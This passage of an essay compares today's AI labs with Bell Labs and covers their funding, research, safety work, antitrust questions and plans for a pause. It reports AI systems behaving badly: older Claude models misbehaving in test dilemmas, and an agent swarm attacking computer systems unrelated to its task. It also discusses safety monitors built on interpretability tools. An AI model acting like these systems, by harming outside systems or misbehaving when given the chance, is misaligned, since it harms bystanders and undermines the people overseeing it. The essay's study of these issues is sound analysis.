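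The essay also argues from history that railways, airlines and the builders of fibre-optic networks created enormous value and kept little of it. But Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, believes that regulation, rather than the economics of infrastructure, kept railway, electricity and telecom companies from collecting more. The Bell System fits that explanation fairly well, because commissions capped its return.

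Narayanan and Kapur nevertheless expect AI labs to make lasting profits by selling products and services built on the models. An AI agent that works alongside every team in a company would gradually pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, so it could become almost impossible to replace. Business software companies have used high switching costs to keep gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. But to do the same, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to beat Microsoft and Google, which already have those customers.

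There are reasonable arguments on both sides, and accounts from a few fast-growing quarters are too little evidence to decide between them. If the labs do lock in their customers, they will have something like AT&T's captive subscribers, but no regulator that expects part of the profits to go to research. They could just as well pay the profits to shareholders.

Rents may also matter less than the analogy suggests, since OpenAI did pioneering research without them while it was still small. It was founded as a non-profit in December 2015 and relied on donations for its first few years. In 2017 its researchers, together with DeepMind's, published a method of training a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The work grew out of a concern with safety, and the method became a standard step in training chatbots. OpenAI also built its early GPT models in these years,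 using a design invented by researchers at Google, which had far more money. By 2019, however, OpenAI had decided that donations would not buy enough computing power to continue at the scale it wanted, so it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best example for the analogy so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The newsletter Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

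The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. It implies that a standard formula for counting prime numbers is never far wrong. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but later said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

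This is basic research. Anyone can use the result, and Anthropic can't charge for it. By the leakage argument, a company facing competition should not have worked on the problem. But Anthropic did benefit, because the proof is an impressive demonstration of what its product can do. Competitive firms therefore have a reason to pay for some basic research, mainly when outsiders will recognise the results and can verify them.

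Ten weeks before the proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this way of choosing problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Hardly anyone needed Fermat's Last Theorem itself, for example, but Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s established a deep connection between two areas of mathematics, and others have built on it ever since.

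It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof will be as fruitful. Few people can learn much from 17 million lines of code, but a version of 76,000 lines followed within a week, and shorter versions should be easier to study. Still, the medallists' objection does point to a real difference from Bell Labs at its best. Shannon found a way to measure information and worked out how much of it a channel could carry. This was not a question mathematicians had been asking for a century, so a company choosing from a list of famous open problems would not have paid for it.

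### Safety research and its horizon

Safety research is more directly useful to the companies that pay for it, since they can apply the results to their own models. It also often requires access that outsiders lack. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which compared several ways of training a model to behave well. Such training is difficult because good behaviour learned in one situation may not carry over to another.

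In one test, the researchers put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas where they might misbehave. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. The researchers then trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although the model only gave advice in the training examples and never faced a dilemma itself, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

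This finding is useful and could help other developers, but it is not a general solution. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, also announced that the team, which had hoped to explain neural networks completely, will now concentrate on safety work that can pay off within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making good progress. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools on its working systems, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

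Eighteen months is very short compared with the thirty years that Bell Labs gave to cellular telephony. But the team gave scientific reasons for the decision, so it shouldn't be taken as proof that investors had lost patience. A short horizon also makes sense if much more capable models may arrive within a few years, because a safety method that takes thirty years could come too late. The change also brings Anthropic closer in one respect to the Bell Labs that Gertner described, because its researchers can use a monitor on a system with real customers. But the company gives up, at least in this team, some of the open-ended work that the analogy would lead one to expect.

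OpenAI's record also raises doubts about how secure such research is inside a company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

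The pledge, which set aside a fixed share of a scarce resource for research, was probably the nearest an AI lab has come to the licence contract. But AT&T had contracts with its operating companies, and commissions examined the payments, whereas OpenAI made its promise to the public, which could not enforce it. *The Next Bell Labs* proposes that an AI lab write a similar rule into the charter of a new laboratory, reserving 15 percent of the computing hours in a designated budget for exploratory work. OpenAI's experience suggests that someone outside management would need the power to enforce such a rule.

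### What the labs publish and what they withhold

The 1956 decree could spread Bell's inventions because the company had patented them. To get a patent, an inventor must publish how the invention works, so the government only had to order free licences. AI labs keep many of their most valuable methods secret. A similar decree would help their competitors much less because it wouldn't reveal those methods.

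METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this secrecy in November 2026. Anthropic had given it internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That may be a sound safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold such evidence for commercial reasons, and readers of the published version cannot tell which reason applied. METR did at least see the evidence, whereas the Bell side withheld some of its project papers even from the California commission.

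Google DeepMind has become more guarded as well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced stricter internal review of papers, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Google had already seen a competitor benefit from its published research. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design underlying nearly all of today's large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. This was another case of the leakage problem. AT&T could tolerate such leaks because its subscribers would pay for the next discovery anyway. Competition gives Google DeepMind a reason to keep its discoveries to itself, which it can do for a while.

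The labs still publish a good deal of research. Anyone can check the Riemann proof, and other developers can try the training methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. *The Next Bell Labs* recommends doing the underlying science in public and training large models in private. This split would work best for mathematics and for safety findings that give competitors little help. It would work less well for a discovery like the transformer, which was both a scientific advance and the basis of a product.

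The closest thing to the 1956 decree today may be Mehta's order in the search case. The U.S. Department of Justice is defending the order's data-sharing provisions on appeal, including their extension to generative AI companies that plan to compete with general search engines. Google calls the remedies contrary to law and asked to have the data-sharing requirement suspended during the appeal. The order makes Google share part of what it gained from its monopoly, as the decree opened up Bell's patents, but it does not require Google DeepMind to share its models or research.

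## Studies and disputes about concentration and capture

Critics of the AI labs make three complaints. The first is about market concentration, in which a few companies hold most of the computing power, data and staff that AI research needs. The second is about research capture, in which companies influence what other people study and publish. The third is about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that ought to restrain them. A company could be guilty of one without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

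### The gap in computing power

Until about 2012, most AI researchers used ordinary processors, so a small university group with a good idea could compete with a company. In 2012 the winners of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, showed that neural networks trained on graphics chips could beat other methods. The computing power used in AI research had been doubling about every two years, but after 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months.

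Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to measure who gained from the change. They used the conferences outside AI, which the new methods had affected much less, to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the change.

| Group | Extra papers a year at each AI conference |
|---|---|
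| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The best universities gained nearly as much as the firms, often by working with them. The divide in 2020 was therefore as much between rich and poor universities as between industry and academia. The study can't fully separate the effect of computing power from the effect of staff, because large firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

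Industry has since pulled far ahead in building models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) quotes figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that industry produced 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. It adds that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. A quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions went to industry, according to a study summarised in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025).

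A supporter of the Bell Labs analogy could see all this as good news. Ahmed and Wahed point out that companies were expanding their AI research while large firms were retreating from science in general. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins, a problem biochemists had been trying to solve for half a century.

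The gap also matters less to people who want to examine models than to those who want to build them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its internals, and the best ones are only some months behind the leading models. But the companies that release them often withhold the training data, and researchers can't learn from a downloaded model how a lab will train its next one. Governments have begun to offer researchers shared computing, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which helps with a shortage of chips but doesn't give researchers access to what companies keep secret.

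### Influence over what researchers study

Gnewuch and Ruas looked for signs of company influence in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They used the acknowledgements to sort the papers by funder, then compared how often other researchers cited each group and what each group cited.

| | Company funding | Public or non-profit funding | No funding named |
|---|---|---|---|
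| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| h-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| "Highly cited" papers | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Average age of works cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Citations that go to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that company-funded papers have more impact, are more insular and lean towards recent work. Only the difference in impact is large, and the 12 percent figure is a poor measure of it. Each "highly cited" percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, so a paper needs 570 citations to count as highly cited if a company funded it, but 893 if a public agency did. The medians are a fairer comparison, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as many citations. One likely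 reason is that companies publish tools, such as Meta's machine-learning software PyTorch, and researchers cite the tools they use.

The evidence of insularity is weak. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average across all the groups, but publicly funded and unfunded papers each cited their own group by an even larger margin above average. The difference in the age of cited works is at most three months. Some papers may also be misclassified, because a paper by a company's own employees may not acknowledge company funding and would then count as unfunded. The study shows that companies pay for work that other researchers use, but it provides little evidence about whether companies steer that work.

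Chesterman and Loy summarise a 2025 study by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, which found that company safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. The study also found that companies are less likely to support work on problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias.

This could be a sensible division of labour. Only an AI company can change how it trains its models, and it is better to fix a fault before release than after. A hospital or a university may be better placed to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others. But outsiders often need records of how people use the system, and the company holds those records. It also has a commercial reason not to study such harms, since the findings could embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. If a company neglects these harms and also withholds the data outsiders need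 to study them, "capture" describes the arrangement better than "division of labour".

Companies have more direct control over their own researchers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and he responded that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals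 had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and an employee can mishandle them with good intentions. But under both accounts, OpenAI decided what counted as sensitive, investigated the matter and imposed the penalty. Any arrangement that relies on a lab's staff to tell evaluators what is going wrong has this weakness.

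### Amodei's call to slow down

The argument over rules intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow their progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two would give researchers time to make models safer.

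He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The idea already had support among the labs' staff. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs had signed a letter saying that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A few days later, OpenAI revealed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

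The second step raises an antitrust problem, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Amodei asked the government to mediate or grant waivers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, did not expect to need a waiver, and pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information.

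### What the law allows

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had worked through the legal question a year earlier. When competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing the justification. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would probably allow two labs to share a test for whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but the labs could be in serious trouble if they agreed not to release new models before June.

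A pause is therefore the hard case. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme in which labs stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| Form of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Labs promise one another to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each lab promises the auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Considerable, though independent tests help the defence |
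| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes labs pause | None |

A 1993 act already protects some joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and the partners can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the act does not protect restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also thinks fear of a lawsuit may deter labs from cooperation that a court would uphold. The agencies added to that fear in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

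Amodei's critics question his motives more than the legal details. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the labs want relief from competition, because customers can switch so easily that a lab that has just paid for an expensive model must soon pay for a better one. An agreement not to compete would end this race, but it would be illegal unless the labs could frighten the government into permitting it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the plan "a cartel by another name".

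Doctorow is right about switching costs, and they give the labs a real reason to want a truce. His claim that the labs lose money with every new customer is less convincing, because Anthropic's accounts, published later, show an operating profit for the second quarter. A selfish motive also doesn't prove that the danger is invented. AT&T had a selfish motive to warn that a breakup would destroy Bell Labs, but long-term research there did decline afterwards.

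Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving the head of the winning company so much control over a slowdown. A legal requirement would partly meet this objection, because Congress would set the terms in public. Amodei has since moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

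Legislation removes the antitrust problem but not the risk of regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Whether he is right depends on the details of the legislation. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills that OpenAI supports, would impose outside audits only on the top labs, which would hardly keep out a start-up. A licence that every developer had to buy could do so.

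Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that even without a pact, dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those of the railway age unless regulators act first. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. The Bell case supports their argument, since ten years passed between the government's lawsuit and the breakup.

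This is a good reason to write any exemption narrowly, but not to forbid joint safety research. Labs can share a test for dangerous capabilities and still compete on price, and regulators can allow that sharing while blocking a merger. The case for a private agreement to pause is much weaker, because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agreement was a safety measure or a cartel.

### Public ownership

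If private funding causes these problems, the government could pay for the work instead. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose this if the two companies fail financially. They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would become utilities with regulated charges, like water or electricity companies.

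The utility half of the plan looks more like the Bell System than today's AI labs do, since regulators would decide what customers paid. But Schneier and Sanders would leave research funding to Congress, so it would depend on annual politics instead of a steady charge on users. A public laboratory would have no shareholders and could study harms that embarrass the industry. But it would have trouble keeping staff, because the plan would match pay to civil service levels and private labs would probably offer far more.

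Several readers who commented on the essay said they did not trust the government with the technology or did not want taxpayers to rescue a failed business. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* also urges governments not to bail out technology companies if the boom collapses. Schneier and Sanders partly agree, since they reject any golden parachute for executives or investors. But their plan starts only after a collapse. Until then, public money could pay for computing power and for safety researchers outside the labs.

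### Whether to work at an AI lab

These disputes bear on whether a safety researcher should accept a job at an AI lab. Joe Rogero, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post against working at AI labs, thinks the answer should always be no. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that none has a workable plan for controlling systems smarter than people. In his view, safety work inside a lab mostly helps the lab continue or gives it an excuse to. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which helped make chatbots marketable. A researcher who makes an important discovery may also be under an agreement not to take it outside the company.

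Rogero doubts that employees can have much influence from within. Many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff have left, and those who stay must ration their objections to keep their positions. A new recruit is unlikely to see the most sensitive information, and can blow the whistle only once. Rogero instead recommends policy work or independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

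The main reply is that some work, such as the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, is very hard to do without a lab's models and computing power. Rogero doesn't deny the value of such research, but objects that the labs put far more effort into making AI powerful than into safety, and will use safety findings to make it more powerful too. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a particular project would speed up AI in general, and whether the lab would build the same systems without it. A method for detecting deception is easier to defend on these grounds than one that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use.

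Amodei offers some evidence that employees have influence. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an employer's account of his own recruiting, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for staff. It works best for practices that applicants can see, and it requires that they have several labs to choose from. If Wheeler's consolidation happened, researchers would lose much of this leverage.

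Embedded evaluation may avoid the choice. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators under the arrangement that Amodei proposed, so a researcher at an organisation like METR could see a lab's training methods without being on its payroll. For now, the lab can decide what evaluators may publish, and their access depends on a voluntary promise.

For people who do join a lab, OpenAI's record suggests first settling how much computing power the team will get, what its members may publish, and what they may tell outside evaluators. A researcher with competing offers is most likely to get those terms in writing before accepting one.
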